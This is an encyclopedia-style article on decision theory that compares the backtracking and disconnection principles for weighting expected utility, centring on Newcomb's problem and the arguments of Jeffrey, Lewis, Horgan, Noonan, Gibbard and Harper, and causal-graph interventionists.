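# The backtracking and disconnection principles: which probabilities belong in an expected-utility calculation

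## Newcomb's problem and the choice of probabilities

The backtracking principle and the disconnection principle are two rules for choosing the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation, the standard method in decision theory for comparing acts under uncertainty. The two rules give the same result in most everyday decisions, but they differ when a choice is evidence of some fact but does nothing to cause it. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money that philosophers have argued over since 1969.

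### Expected utility and its weights

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world may be that, together with the act, fixes the outcome. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The states must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them obtains. The expected utility of an act A is then a weighted sum over the states S₁ to Sₙ:

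EU(A) = w(S₁, A) · u(A & S₁) + w(S₂, A) · u(A & S₂) + … + w(Sₙ, A) · u(A & Sₙ)

Here u(A & S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and w(S, A) is the weight the agent gives state S when evaluating act A. The weights are probabilities, so for each act they add up to one. On this theory, a rational agent picks an act with at least as high an expected utility as any alternative. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the weight is P(S if A), the probability of the state if one performs the act, but the formula doesn't specify how to interpret "if".

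One might hope to avoid the question by giving each state a single probability, whatever the agent does. A student deciding whether to study for an exam shows why this fails. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts these utilities on her options:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. If she gives passing the same probability in both rows, not studying has the higher expected utility whatever that probability is, because it is better by 4 in the first column and by 6 in the second. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes her more likely to pass. In the textbook she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not. With those weights, studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1,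 and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

The student's bad argument relied on dominance. One act dominates another when it does better in every state, and in her table not studying dominates studying. But dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

Older decision theory had no direct way to write this dependence into the table. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes how this changed. In Leonard Savage's framework, each column has a single probability, which is the same in every row. Richard Jeffrey added a second table that gives the probability of each state given each act, and he used these conditional probabilities as the weights. The conditional probability P(S|A) is the probability of S on the assumption that A is done, and it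 is defined as P(S & A) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

For the student, the backtracking principle and the disconnection principle both give passing a weight of 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying is evidence that she will pass because it helps her to pass. The two principles agree on the assumption that the whole gap between 0.9 and 0.2 is an effect of studying. If conscientious students tend to study and would do better than others in exams even without studying, part of the gap reflects what kind of student she is, and the two principles give different weights.

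Conditional probability does not distinguish between these two sources of the gap, because it measures how strongly one event indicates another, whether or not the first causes the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, a second head becomes more probable because the first is evidence that the coin favors heads, but the first toss has no causal effect on the second.

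### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a decision problem with this feature in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, but not what she forecast.

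| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

(In Nozick's original version both boxes are opaque. Schmidtz and Wright make one transparent, as most later writers do, because it is easier to explain and leaves the structure alone.)

The order of events matters, and Neal (2026) sets it out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor examines the participant, makes the forecast and fills the boxes. After that, nobody can change the contents. The participant then goes into a separate room, with pen and paper and ample time to think. If the participant deliberated before the predictor filled the boxes, the deliberation might influence the forecast, and the choice would have an ordinary causal link to the money. The predictor also cannot see the future, and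 Neal notes that Nozick explicitly set aside influence backwards in time.

The forecast and the choice therefore match for some ordinary reason. In the usual story, the participant's earlier brain state or character shapes both. Such a factor, which produces both the choice and the state correlated with it, is called a common cause. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, describes Newcomb problems in general as ones where agents see their acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions they would promote or prevent if they could.

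Neal also defines the predictor's accuracy exactly, as a number R such that a forecast of one-boxing has probability R given that the participant takes one box, and a forecast of two-boxing has probability R given that the participant takes both. Saying only that the predictor is "right 95 percent of the time" would not be enough. If 95 of every 100 participants take one box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone, she is right about all 95 of them but wrong about every two-boxer, and a participant's choice is no evidence of what is in the box. Isaac Levi pointed to an ambiguity of this sort in 1975 and concluded that the problem had no determinate solution. Neal stipulates the reading on which the choice is evidence. For simplicity, he also assumes that participants care only about money, value each extra dollar equally, and play once, so nobody has a reputation with the predictor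 to protect.

Nozick used the case to show that two principles of choice can conflict. By dominance, the agent should take both boxes, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns. By expected utility with Jeffrey's conditional probabilities, the agent should take only the opaque box. Given one-boxing, the predictor very probably forecast one-boxing, so most of the weight in the top row falls on $1,000,000, while given two-boxing, most of the weight in the bottom row falls on $1,000.

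In the exam case, an apparently dominant act was a bad choice, and letting the weights vary with the act corrected the error. That does not settle Newcomb's problem, because studying changes the chance of passing, whereas taking one box does not change what is in it. The rule that states must be independent of acts is ambiguous between two kinds of independence, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes. A state is probabilistically independent of an act when the act is no evidence for or against it, and causally independent when the act has no influence on it. The prediction is causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it.

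Redrawing the table does not get around this. Schmidtz and Wright set out a second version, whose columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken":

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The possible payments are the same as before, but now neither act dominates. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of participant, whether the forecast is correct is probabilistically independent of the participant's choice. But it depends causally on the choice, because once the forecast has been made, the choice determines whether it is correct. So a person who demands probabilistic independence will prefer this table, a person who demands causal independence will prefer the earlier one, and each can accuse the other of making the student's mistake.

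Neal counts 57 years of debate without a consensus, and the best available poll supports him. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers in 2020. In its *Survey Results*, 39.0 percent accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, 31.2 percent accepted or leaned toward taking one, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer. (The total exceeds 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) These percentages cover 1,071 people. The other 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, more than for any other main question in the survey. The poll asked only which boxes to take, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. Neal defends the causal argument for taking both boxes, but he would take one if the predictor worked by simulating the participant's thoughts.

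### The two principles

Nozick's essay presents a conflict between expected utility and dominance, but it can also be put as a disagreement about how to calculate expected utility. If each state has the same probability whichever act is chosen, an act that does better in every state must have the higher expected utility. The two principles can therefore conflict only if the probabilities of the states differ between acts. The disagreement is about whether the probability of a forecast already made may depend on the choice that follows it.

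Under the backtracking principle, the agent should weigh each state by its probability given the act, or by the probability it would have if the act were done, allowing past states to vary with the act. Under the disconnection principle, the agent should treat the act as cut off from its causes, so that a state's probability varies with the act only if the act would causally affect that state.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows the backtracking principle reasons from her act to its likely origins, and from those to whether the million is there. If she takes one box, she was probably the sort of person the predictor would expect to take one box, so the million is probably there. An agent who follows the disconnection principle supposes that the act occurs but holds fixed everything before it, including the brain state the predictor examined, so the million has the same probability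 whether she takes one box or two.

Both agents can hold the same beliefs about the case. They can agree that the predictor is reliable, that a common cause explains the predictor's success, and that their own choices have causes and do not affect the past. They differ over what to hold fixed when they compare their options by supposing that they take one or the other.

The names of the two principles are descriptive labels, but "backtracking" is already a term in the debate. A backtracking counterfactual says what would have been different earlier if something later had been different. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, reports a common view that the right solution depends on whether such counterfactuals are plausible here. If the prediction would have been different had the choice been different, one-boxing seems rational; if not, the dominance argument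 seems to succeed. John Martin Fischer disputed this view, arguing that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson replied that this argument fails. Their exchange concerns what would have been the case, whereas the two principles concern the weights in an expected-utility calculation. A philosopher could accept a backtracking counterfactual as true and still refuse to base the weights on it.

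Arif Ahmed states a related pair of principles in his introduction to a 2018 collection of essays on the problem. According to *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), Ahmed's Causal Principle is that a rational agent does what she thinks will cause her to realize her aims, and his Evidential Principle is that she does what gives her the best evidence that she will realize them. The backtracking and disconnection principles are narrower than Ahmed's, since they fix only the probabilities in the expected-utility calculation and not which act a rational agent chooses.

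Ahmed's two principles correspond to the two theories that dominate the literature. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility, using Jeffrey's conditional probabilities as weights, so that w(S, A) is P(S|A). It is the main theory that follows the backtracking principle, though not the only possible one, since Terry Horgan defends one-boxing using backtracking counterfactuals. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of theories that rank acts by the outcomes they are expected to cause. These theories follow the disconnection principle in different notations. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version, w(S, A) is the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A. Huttegger writes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the probabilities in all versions of CDT capture the agent's beliefs about the causal structure of the world, and that EDT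 and CDT conflict whenever those beliefs differ from the agent's beliefs about what is evidence for what.

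## The backtracking principle and the case for it

The backtracking principle has two versions. The conditional version weights each state S by its probability given the act A, P(S|A), as evidential decision theory does. The counterfactual version weights S by the probability of the statement "if I did A, S would obtain", on a reading that lets the past vary with the act. Both versions can support taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but some objections apply to only one of them.

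### Jeffrey's rule

Richard Jeffrey stated the conditional version in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take only the opaque box". The value of the act is its desirability, which Jeffrey writes in *Decision* as a conditional expectation of utility:

des A = E(u | A)

With a finite list of states, des A is the sum of P(S|A) · u(A & S) over the states S. An agent prefers A to B when des A is greater than des B.

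Propositions that nobody can bring about also have a desirability. Jeffrey notes that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing he cannot affect the weather. Desirability therefore measures how good it would be to learn that a proposition is true, and an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule chooses the act that would be the best news.

One attraction of the rule is that the agent needs only probabilities and utilities, not separate beliefs about what causes what. A causal theorist also needs a view about which states an act would affect, and philosophers disagree about what causation is.

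The rule also fits the way people bet. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, recounts Nozick's point that a third person could rationally bet, at high odds, that someone who takes both boxes will get only $1,000. If the payment were delayed, the two-boxer ought to offer such a bet himself. So the two-boxer accepts the conditional probabilities as betting odds, and a defender of Jeffrey's rule can ask why he should choose by different ones. The two-boxer can answer that betting on what is in a box only requires estimating its contents, whereas choosing requires comparing options.

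For a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time about each kind of participant, Craig gives the calculation as follows, with utility equal to dollars:

EU(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing comes out ahead by $799,000, and the predictor could be far less accurate without changing the result. If R is her accuracy about both kinds of participant, the two expected utilities are:

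EU(one box) = 1,000,000R

EU(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − R) + 1,000R = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

One-boxing has the higher expected utility when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, or when R is greater than 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough, because the million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box. The million must be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by over 0.001, because that difference times $1,000,000 has to exceed the $1,000 that the one-boxer gives up. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead, the threshold for R would rise to 0.55.

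Jeffrey himself came to doubt that Newcomb problems are proper decision problems. He argued that they give the agent too much information about conditional probabilities. The agent learns how strongly each act indicates each state and also how strongly each state indicates each act, and these numbers together determine how probable each act is. Let A be one-boxing and B the presence of the million. Then:

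P(A) / P(not A) = [P(A|B) × P(B|not A)] / [P(not A|B) × P(B|A)]

Suppose the indications are 90 percent reliable in both directions. The right-hand side is then (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9), or 1, so the agent must think himself exactly as likely to take one box as two. But by the end of deliberation one act has a probability near 1, which is impossible unless at least one of the numbers changes. Jeffrey concluded that if we exclude such problems as bogus, his original rule is adequate for genuine decisions.

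His objection does not apply to every statement of the problem. Neal's definition of accuracy fixes only the probability of each forecast given each choice. So the probability that the agent one-boxes given that the million is there can change as he makes up his mind, while the expected payoffs stay at $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

### Lewis's two readings of counterfactuals

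The counterfactual version relies on a distinction that David Lewis drew in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979). A possible world is a complete way things could be. On Lewis's theory, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds that make A true and otherwise most resemble the actual world. Resemblance is vague, since two worlds can be alike in one respect and different in another, and context helps settle which respects matter.

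Under what Lewis called the standard resolution of this vagueness, the most similar worlds share the actual past until just before the time of A. A small violation of the laws of nature then produces A, and events continue lawfully from there. As *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss, 2002) summarizes, backtracking counterfactuals are then usually false, while many that run forward in time are true. For example, if I dropped the glass now, it would hit the ground, but yesterday would have been the same.

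On a backtracking resolution, the past may differ so that A comes about in the usual way. Suppose a man who insists on eight hours' sleep got up at 8 a.m. after going to bed at midnight. We would naturally say that if he had got up at 6 a.m., he would have gone to bed at 10 p.m. Lewis accepted that special contexts call for this reading. He thought that conditionals read this way often have their own grammar, as in "what would have had to be the case", and that people return to the standard reading outside those contexts.

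In Newcomb's problem, the two resolutions disagree about what a participant who took one box and found $1,000,000 would have received if he had taken both. On the standard resolution, the million would still have been there, so he would have received $1,001,000. On a backtracking resolution, the predictor would have foreseen that he would take both and left the opaque box empty, so the participant would have received $1,000. Lewis held that the standard resolution is the right one here, because whether the million is there is causally independent of the choice.

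Terence Horgan argued for backtracking in "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" (1981). He ranks possible worlds so that keeping the predictor accurate matters more than perfectly matching the actual past. The world most similar to ours in which a one-boxer takes both boxes is therefore one in which the predictor forecast that he would. An agent who weights utilities by the probabilities of these counterfactuals is following the counterfactual version of the backtracking principle.

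### Where the two versions disagree

Whether Horgan's weights equal Jeffrey's depends on which worlds count as most similar when the predictor might be wrong. Suppose she is right in the most similar worlds if she is actually right, and wrong in them if she is actually wrong. Then "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true exactly when her forecast is correct, whichever act the agent actually performs. Its probability is the overall probability that she is correct. The conditional probability of the million given one-boxing is the probability that she is correct given that he takes one box. The two are equal if she is equally accurate about both kinds of participant, as in the 90 percent calculation.

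The counterfactual version and Jeffrey's rule differ when the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone. Suppose an agent knows that this is her method and is 95 percent sure that he will take one box, so that she is 95 percent likely to be correct about him. If the weights follow the counterfactuals just described, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. Yet the million is certain to be there, so by Jeffrey's rule two-boxing is better by $1,000. Jeffrey's rule is clearly right about this case. A defender of the counterfactual version should say that the most similar worlds keep the predictor's method rather than her success, so that she would have forecast one-boxing whatever he did. But the defender then needs an account of which regularities to preserve, whereas an agent who uses conditional probabilities needs only the probabilities he already has.

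The conditional version has its own problem when P(A) is zero, because P(S|A) is then undefined. If an agent becomes certain that he will take both boxes, he no longer has a probability for the million given one-boxing, though he can still ask what would happen if he took one box. If he leaves even a small probability that he will one-box, the conditional probability is defined and can stay as high as before.

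Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that counterfactuals bring Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT much closer to Jeffrey's EDT than it first appears. He thinks their followers must either accept this or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

### Horgan's argument

Both readings of counterfactuals are legitimate in some contexts, so Horgan needed a reason to prefer the backtracking reading in this one. Craig reports that Horgan's 1981 argument was practical. The chooser is overwhelmingly convinced that the predictor is accurate, so he is nearly certain that she has forecast his choice correctly. Worlds in which she errs are therefore irrelevant to his decision. On the backtracking reading, the nearest world for each act is one in which she is right, so that reading suits the decision better. Horgan thought that two-boxers had no comparable argument for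 the standard reading and could only appeal again to the intuition that two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

Fischer thinks that two-boxers can grant the backtracking counterfactuals. He assumes that an agent can perform only acts that extend the actual past, so the reasons relevant to deliberation are those that hold in worlds with that past. Suppose the million is already in the box. It may be true that the box would have been empty if the agent had been going to take both, but he cannot reach a world where it is empty. This reply works against anyone who thinks the counterfactuals settle the matter by themselves. But it assumes that the agent should hold the past fixed when he compares his options, which a follower of the backtracking principle denies.

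By 1985, in "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate", Horgan no longer thought he could break the deadlock. He presented it as a conflict between two ideas of what is in the chooser's power. The two-boxer reasons that if the million is there, he has the power to get either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is not, he has the power to get either $1,000 or nothing. Either way, two-boxing gives him the better of the outcomes in his power. The one-boxer considers the case in which he is certain that the predictor has forecast correctly. He reasons that he cannot falsify her forecast, so he has the power to take one box and get $1,000,000 or to take both and get $1,000, but not to get $1,001,000. Horgan found no neutral way to choose between these ideas.

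To make the one-boxer's idea of power more vivid, Horgan described a hungry prisoner who faces execution the next day. One box contains a delicious meal. The other contains a note that will set the prisoner free if the predictor forecast that he would leave the meal, and nothing if she forecast that he would take it. The prisoner is certain that her forecast is correct. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would leave the meal and grumble afterwards that they had given it up for nothing. The example shows how tempting one-boxing can be, but it is weak evidence about what is rational, since the stakes would frighten a convinced two-boxer too.

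Horgan's third essay, "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" (2015), omits counterfactuals altogether. They had made his argument depend on a disputed choice between readings, and his reason for choosing the backtracking reading was the chooser's knowledge that the predictor is reliable. In the later essay he argues from that knowledge directly. He calls it act-independent, meaning that the chooser has it without relying on any evidence about which act he will do. The argument then runs as follows:

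1. The chooser has act-independent knowledge that the prediction is very probably right.
2. He will get $1,001,000 or $0 only if the prediction is wrong.
3. He may therefore disregard those two outcomes when he decides.
4. The outcomes that remain are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.
5. So it is rational for him to take one box.

A critic can deny that anyone could have the knowledge in step 1. If a chooser infers that his act will match the prediction from knowing what he will do and what was predicted, he relies on evidence about his act. He might instead infer the match from some mechanism that links the causes of the prediction to the causes of the act. But the critic says that if this mechanism fixes the act regardless of his deliberation, he has no decision to make, and if his deliberation leaves the act open, he can no longer know that the act and the prediction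 will match.

The requirement behind this objection is too strict. A person can know that two copies of today's newspaper report the same football score without knowing the score, if he knows that the same press printed both. Likewise, a long record of success can support the belief that a forecast is right before anyone knows what it is. A reliable forecast also doesn't make deliberation pointless. A predictor who knows how someone reasons may be able to tell what that person will decide, but the person's reasoning still determines what he does.

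The requirement of act-independence does matter, however, because it excludes the predictor who forecasts one-boxing for everyone. An agent can expect her to be right about him only because he expects to take one box. The natural way to make the requirement precise is to say that the prediction must be very probably right given either act. The million is then very probable given one-boxing and very improbable given two-boxing, and Jeffrey uses these conditional probabilities. Without counterfactuals, then, Horgan's argument becomes a defense of the conditional version.

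Two-boxers will reject step 3. Each column of the Newcomb table contains one outcome in which the prediction is right and one in which it is wrong. A chooser who disregards every wrong prediction removes one option from each column, so he compares the result of one-boxing in one state with the result of two-boxing in the other. Two-boxers think he should compare the options within each state, however unlikely he is to choose one of them.

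Horgan came to accept that he could not refute this view. He claimed only that a chooser may rationally disregard the outcomes in which the prediction is wrong, not that he must. In *Essays on Paradoxes*, Horgan traces Newcomb's problem to the ordinary concept of practical rationality, which contains standards that can conflict directly. One standard favors the act with the higher expected utility, and another favors the act that dominates. He concludes that neither cancels the other, because both are part of being rational. He would still take one box himself, for a personal reason: he expects to regret either choice, and he would rather regret passing up $1,000 than regret being the kind of person whom the predictor expected to take both.

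### Noonan's argument from aims

Harold Noonan reaches a firmer conclusion than Horgan in *Two-boxing is irrational*. He allows two-boxers to interpret "if I took one box" in the standard, non-backtracking way, and asks what they could be aiming at. He considers an agent who wants only money and has decided to take both boxes but has not yet done so. The agent trusts the predictor, so he expects the opaque box to be empty. He cannot say he is doing what will get him the most money, because he agrees that he will almost certainly get $1,000,000 if he takes one box. Nor can he say his aim is to get more than nothing, because one-boxing would achieve that too. According to Noonan, the agent can only say that he wants to get more than he would if he took one box.

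Noonan does not think this is enough to justify the act. His principle, RATGEN, concerns aims that an agent can state only with a subjunctive conditional, a statement of what would happen if something else happened. Such an aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it generates another aim that the agent can state without the conditional and that the act fulfills.

Noonan gives the example of a man who wants to make more from a deal than his rival would have made in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million with honest effort or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes that his rival would have made $1 million. His desire to outdo the rival gives him a plain aim, to make more than $1 million, which rules out the easy option. It gives him no reason to choose between the other two.

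The committed two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so he believes he would get $0 if he took only that box. His desire to do better than he would by one-boxing therefore becomes the aim of getting more than $0. But he cannot deny that he will get more than $0 if he one-boxes, so this aim gives him no reason to prefer two-boxing. A committed one-boxer simply aims to get $1,000,000 and does not expect to achieve this by taking both boxes. Noonan concludes that only one-boxing can still be justified once the agent has decided on it, and that two-boxing is therefore irrational.

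Noonan accepts some acts that withhold cooperation or ignore what others might do. In an example from David Hume, a farmer refuses to help his neighbor with the harvest because he expects no help in return. Noonan thinks the refusal is rational because the farmer has a clear aim, to spend the day at leisure.

A two-boxer can reject RATGEN, as Noonan recognizes, because people choosing between options routinely ask what difference each would make, and that question is subjunctive. A two-boxer might also accept the principle but reject Noonan's application of it. He knows that if he took only the opaque box, he would get exactly what it contains. His desire to do better than that therefore generates the aim of getting more than the opaque box contains. This aim needs no subjunctive conditional, and he can achieve it by taking both boxes but not by taking only the opaque box. Noonan could reply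 that a person who wants only money has no reason to care about getting more than a particular box contains. But the two-boxer has such a reason if he should treat the box's contents as fixed when he compares his options. RATGEN does not settle whether he should, so the argument does not resolve the original disagreement.

### Coherence of character over time

Noonan examines an agent who has just made a decision, but Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, think that rationality depends on a longer stretch of a person's life. They argue that a person is rational when her beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit with one another and with her evidence, and that her decision is rational only if her reasons for it fit with the rest of her mind.

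They apply this idea to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor interviews each player before filling the boxes and is right 99 percent of the time. They assume that the predictor's success is lawful rather than lucky; if it were luck, they would take both boxes. Something about the player that the predictor can detect at the interview must then lead to the player's choice. A rational player's choice depends on her psychological makeup, which also influences the forecast, so it is a common cause of her choice and of what is in the box. They conclude that the dominance argument is mistaken because it treats the choice as independent of the contents.

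They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the club has hit the ball, so it cannot affect the ball's flight. Yet a golfer with a sore shoulder who plans to stop her swing just after contact will hit bad shots, because she cannot perform the first part properly without the rest. On their view, a Newcomb player's decision is also a single process, which begins by the time of the interview and ends when she takes one box or two. A player who was going to take both boxes would have shown signs of it at the start.

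Viger and colleagues reject Lewis's standard reading for this case for the same reason. On that reading, a small miracle just before the choice would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer. They reply that such a change would conflict with her psychological history and make her choice irrational. They add a dilemma that Horgan had anticipated. If the change did not affect the forecast, the predictor would be wrong, contrary to the predictor's stated record. If it did affect the forecast, the box would be empty, as one-boxers claim.

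Lewis can accept that the predictor would be wrong in the imagined case. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time about what people actually do may still be wrong in a case that never happens, without any change to her record. To rule out that error, we must assume that she would also have been right if the player had chosen differently, which is the backtracking counterfactual Lewis rejects.

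The main reply to the argument from coherence is that two-boxers already accept the common cause. Their dominance argument requires only that the choice has no causal influence on the boxes' contents. Viger and colleagues concede that the final choice neither puts the million in the box nor makes the player the type of person who impressed the predictor as a one-boxer. The golf analogy fails because a golfer decides to follow through before she hits the ball, and that decision affects the shot, whereas the player's final choice does not affect the contents. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem does not allow for such an early decision. If the player could make one and it influenced the forecast, a causal decision theorist could agree that she should commit to one box.

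Coherence is also not enough to establish which choice is rational. Viger and colleagues describe a philosophy student who accepts the dominance argument, takes both boxes and wins $1,000. Her choice fits her beliefs, and the predictor easily foresees it. Their case against her therefore depends on how little she wins, not on any conflict within her mind.

One variation shows that Viger and colleagues are defending something other than the backtracking principle. Gibbard and Harper imagined a player who may look inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the extra $1,000. Once she has seen the million, its probability is 1 whichever act she chooses, so by Jeffrey's rule she should take the $1,000 as well. Viger and colleagues object that the case conflicts with the predictor's record, because a player could look in the box, work out the forecast, and do the opposite. They still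 think the best strategy is to leave the $1,000, provided such players are rare enough for the predictor to remain accurate, because people with that strategy are the most likely to find the million. That is a reason to be the kind of person who would leave the $1,000 before the predictor makes her forecast, but it does not change the probabilities for a player who is already looking at the money.

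## The disconnection principle and the case for it

The disconnection principle allows a state's probability to vary with the act only if the act would make a difference to that state. Philosophers have given several accounts of what it is to make a difference. Gibbard and Harper use non-backtracking counterfactuals, David Lewis uses hypotheses about what depends on the agent's act, and interventionists use causal graphs. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing on each of these accounts, however probable it is that the opaque box is full.

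### Gibbard and Harper's formula

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she did each act. Their paper first appeared in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it develops a proposal that Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis in 1972. If A □→ S stands for "if I did A, S would obtain", the expected utility of A is:

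U(A) = P(A □→ S₁) · u(A & S₁) + … + P(A □→ Sₙ) · u(A & Sₙ)

The weights in the expected-utility formula are the agent's probabilities for whole counterfactuals. The formula alone does not distinguish the two principles, because Horgan could use backtracking counterfactuals in it. Gibbard and Harper need the non-backtracking reading, which holds fixed everything except the act and whatever it influences.

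A rainy day shows how much depends on the reading. In *An argument against some causal decision theories*, a person would like to go for a walk, but only if it is not raining, and it is raining heavily. Since she walks only in dry weather, there is a backtracking sense in which it would be dry if she went out. If she used that reading in the formula, she would give dry weather a high weight and walk out into the rain. On the non-backtracking reading it would still be raining, so she should stay in. (An agent who uses Jeffrey's rule also stays in. She can see the rain, so dry weather has a probability of zero given either act.)

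In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. His choice has no influence on the contents, so the box would be full if he took one box exactly when it is full already, and the same goes for taking both. Both counterfactuals therefore have probability p:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p. Spencer and Wells derive the same difference in *Why Take Both Boxes?* and point out that it does not depend on the agent's credences (his degrees of belief).

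Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the formula works only if there is a definite fact about which outcome each act would produce. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who takes it loses $99 or $100. But if nothing determines how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue. Both then have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it.

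### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis's version, from 1981, avoids this result. A dependency hypothesis states in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent are causally affected by his present act, and in what way. The agent may be unsure which hypothesis is true. Lewis weights each one by its unconditional probability:

U(A) = P(K₁) · V(A & K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) · V(A & Kₙ)

V is Jeffrey's desirability, so V(A & K) is the desirability of doing A when K is true. Jeffrey's rule can use the same hypotheses:

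des A = P(K₁|A) · V(A & K₁) + … + P(Kₙ|A) · V(A & Kₙ)

The only difference is that Lewis uses P(K) where Jeffrey uses P(K|A). Lewis's agent may believe that his act is evidence about which hypothesis is true, but he does not let that evidence affect the weights.

Two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Either the box is full and would be full whatever the agent took, or it is empty and would be empty whatever he took. If their probabilities are p and 1 − p, the calculation is the same as Gibbard and Harper's, and two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead.

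Hypotheses can also concern chances. The agent can be certain that heads would have a chance of one half if he took the coin bet. The bet is then worth −$99.50, and he should refuse it. Lewis assumed that there is always a fact about what the chances would be, but he had misgivings. Gallow quotes an example from James Joyce, who asks how likely it is that, if you had one more child than you ever will, that child would become a dentist. Joyce thinks the actual facts do not support any particular answer. He and Howard Sobel therefore use a more general method, imaging, in which the agent spreads each possible world's probability over the worlds that might have resulted if he had done the act.

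Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that, as a young follower of the theory, he thought this view played down their differences too much. Gallow largely agrees with Lewis, and proves that the theorists' formulas for expected utility give the same results when the counterfactual facts are determinate enough and the agent has no special evidence about the future.

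Gallow also uses an example from Brian Hedden to clarify what kind of causation the theory requires. You want a window broken, and another person has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whether or not you throw. Gallow says that you have no influence over whether it breaks, and he argues that influence is what matters in causal decision theory. If you follow the disconnection principle, you assign the same probability to the window breaking whether or not you throw, so you save yourself the effort.

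### Deleting the arrows into the act

Interventionists draw variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows between them. An intervention sets a variable from outside and removes the influence of its usual causes. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, illustrates the method with a firing squad. If a court orders an execution, the captain signals. Each of two executioners fires if and only if the captain signals, and one bullet is enough to kill the prisoner.

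Suppose the court gave no order and nobody fired. To find out what would have happened if the first executioner had fired, we delete the arrow from the captain to him, set his variable to "fires", and leave the other causal relations unchanged. The captain still does not signal and the second executioner does not fire, but the prisoner dies. Someone reasoning backwards from the shot would conclude instead that the captain had signaled and both men had fired.

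The simplest graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's earlier character to his choice, and another from his character to the contents of the box, by way of the forecast. The choice and the contents both have arrows to the payoff. Let F be the state in which the box is full, and let c range over the possible characters. An agent who uses conditional probabilities calculates:

P(F|A) = sum over c of P(c|A) · P(F|c)

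An agent who treats the act as an intervention deletes the arrow from character to choice. The act then gives no information about character, so P(c) replaces P(c|A):

P(F|do(A)) = sum over c of P(c) · P(F|c) = P(F)

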